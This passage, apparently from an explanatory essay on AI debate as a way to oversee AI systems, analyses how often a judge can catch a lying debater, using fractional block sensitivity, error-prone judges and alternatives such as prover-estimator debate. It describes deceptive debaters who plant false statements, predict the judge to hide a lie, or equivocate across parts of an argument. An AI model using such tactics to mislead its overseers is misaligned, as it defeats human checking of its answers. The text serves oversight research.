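In their example, Alice defends an assumption in a research project by claiming that most published papers support it. Suppose she says that 66 of 99 papers do. If her conclusion is false, no more than 49 really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. A random check of one of the 66 therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing a false statement, even if Bob doesn't know beforehand which ones are false.

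If Bob's opponent says that only 50 papers support her conclusion, a single false statement is enough to make it wrong. A random check then has a 1 in 50 chance of finding that statement, and Bob may have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the new rules, he can object to the claim instead.

The measure of delicacy is again ρ, which mathematicians call fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, give each part i of the argument a weight tᵢ of zero or more. Any set of parts that would overturn the conclusion if they all turned out to be wrong must have a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total that satisfies this condition is ρ:

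ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every set of parts that would overturn the conclusion

Overturning Alice's conclusion would require 17 of the 66 supporting papers to be wrong. Each paper therefore gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob picks each part with probability tᵢ/ρ, where tᵢ is the part's weight. If the conclusion is false, Alice's false statements are enough to overturn it, so their weights add up to at least 1. Bob then picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

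| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | False statements needed if the claim is wrong | Chance that one check finds a false statement | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last two columns assume that Alice includes as few false statements as she can. If she includes more, Bob is more likely to find one.

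If a statement about a paper is too complicated for the judge, Alice divides it into parts as well. With d levels of division, Bob's chance of ending on a false statement is at least 1/ρᵈ, and there can be up to qᵈ statements at the bottom level. With ρ = 4, q = 99 and d = 5, ρᵈ is 1,024 and qᵈ is about 9.5 billion.

A chance of 1 in 1,024 means that Bob will usually miss the lie in a single debate. About 3,070 repetitions are needed for a 95 percent chance of catching it. If each ends with a human judge spending five minutes on one small question, the total is about 256 hours, compared with some 790 million hours to check everything. That is an enormous saving, but few people would spend 256 hours on one answer. With only two levels, 47 repetitions would be enough, and the judge would need about four hours. (If Bob can predict the judge's answers, he could presumably do most of the searching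 himself and show the judge only a false statement.)

The new method also has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. These guarantees hold for each question separately, and neither debater can do better than to play honestly, whatever the other does.

### What to limit and what to charge for

A tight word limit on each turn could increase the work needed to check these debates. Suppose Alice's argument rests on 10,000 small pieces of evidence and ρ is 4 at every level. If she can list 100 parts at a time, she needs two levels, and Bob finds a lie at least 1 time in 16. If a word limit allows her only 10 parts at a time, she needs four levels, and his chance may fall to 1 in 256.

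Penalizing each word has a similar fault. Alice would lose more points for citing 66 papers than for citing 50, although a false claim that relies on 66 is far easier to expose. A penalty based on the work of checking would rise with ρᵈ, because each new level multiplies the number of repetitions by ρ. That is much faster than the flat penalty of 0.05 points a round that Michael and colleagues used. Their debates didn't divide claims into levels, however, so their penalty wasn't necessarily too low.

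Irrelevant material does little harm under these rules. If Alice adds 1,000 papers that have no bearing on the conclusion, each gets a weight of zero and Bob never picks it. This works because Alice must state how her conclusion depends on each part. In discovery, a party that hands over a million documents doesn't have to say what any of them prove. The closest requirement is the duty to organise documents by request, but that only links a document to a question the other side asked.

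The measure also explains why random sampling could settle some questions about the ChatGPT logs but can't be relied on to find one damaging memo. An estimate of how often ChatGPT copies articles hardly changes if a few conversations are misclassified. But if a company claims that none of its million documents is damaging, one damaging memo disproves the claim, so ρ is a million.

Under the October rules, the company would lose as soon as the other side objected to that claim, even if it was true. A court couldn't adopt such a rule, because an innocent company may have no other way to describe its files. In training, rejecting some true claims does less harm, and it rewards a debater for finding a stronger argument if one exists.

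### Judges who make mistakes

All these proofs assume the judge answers the final small question correctly. Even rare mistakes would matter, because debates so seldom end on a false statement. If the judge wrongly rejected 1 percent of true statements, an honest Alice would lose about 31 of 3,070 debates and a careful liar about 34, a difference well within the range of chance. Telling them apart reliably would take more than 100,000 debates and precise knowledge of the judge's error rate.

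Running more debates doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes consistently. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out how a developer might argue that an AI system trained by debate is safe. They expect random errors to average out during training, but worry more about claims that exploit a bias many people share. They consider reliable human judgment one of the hardest parts of their argument to establish.

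Using several judges helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. When Carro and colleagues combined human judges' votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. The same method did not significantly improve accuracy for AI judges, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. In panels of copies of one model, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one. In panels of different models, a judge in the minority gave up a wrong answer more often, but those judges also had different personas, so the mix of models may not be the reason.

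*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) assumes that a person checking a single AI system can make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. This is a more realistic basis for a proof, but someone has to measure both rates for each kind of task.

### Claims that don't divide well

An AI system may know something only because it has seen many examples, much as an experienced mechanic can recognise a fault by its sound. Buhl and colleagues point out that such knowledge may not break down into statements a person can check, in which case debate would fail to establish a true answer. They are more concerned about false answers that break down too easily. A debater could use "complaint" to mean a written safety report in one part of an argument and any grumble in another, and a judge who sees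 only one part wouldn't notice. They consider prover-estimator debate vulnerable to this, whereas cross-examination can catch it.

Long proofs are a problem for a different reason. If a conclusion needs every step, ρ equals the number of steps. The warehouse supervisor's case might have a ρ of only 3, since it needs to show that she complained, that her manager knew and that he dismissed her for complaining. A mathematical proof with 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the rest.

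The judge must also be able to understand a step on its own. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) raises the concern that a debate could grow too long for a person to follow. Cross-examination is meant to let the judge rule without following the whole debate, and this works when the step is a line of addition. But a sentence from a legal argument may make sense only to someone who has read the previous ten pages, and the 23 bits would then understate how much the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

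### Judgment as a black box

Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better under their assumptions. If ρ is the sensitivity at every level and the judge may be wrong with probability at most ε, Bob and the judge together need at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ answers from human judgment. With ρ = 4, d = 5 and a 5 percent error rate, this lower bound is about 922 answers, so the 3,070 repetitions are less than four times the bound.

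The proof assumes that the debaters can learn what a person would decide only by asking, or by predicting the answer one question at a time. In other areas of computer science, researchers have found much stronger methods by using the inner workings of the computation they want to check. Li and colleagues think doing this with human judgment is implausible, since it would be like reading the code in a person's head. But they leave open whether a weaker assumption about how people judge would allow a better method.

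Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, try to do without the second debater. They doubt that two AI systems will have equal abilities or that one of them will be truthful. In their method, one system proves its answer to a judge who makes a few random checks. If the answer would stay the same despite errors in a fraction ε of the human judgments behind it, the number of checks grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. If the judgments follow a sufficiently simple mathematical formula, one check is enough. Human opinions probably don't follow such a formula, though a database can be converted into that form.

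Removing the second debater doesn't make an argument easier to check if its answer depends on every judgment being right. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the judge may have to check all the judgments in such an argument. They suggest making the result less dependent on any single judgment by asking several people the same question, or asking it in several wordings, and taking the majority answer. Asking three people instead of one triples the reading, and it doesn't correct a mistake that all three would make.
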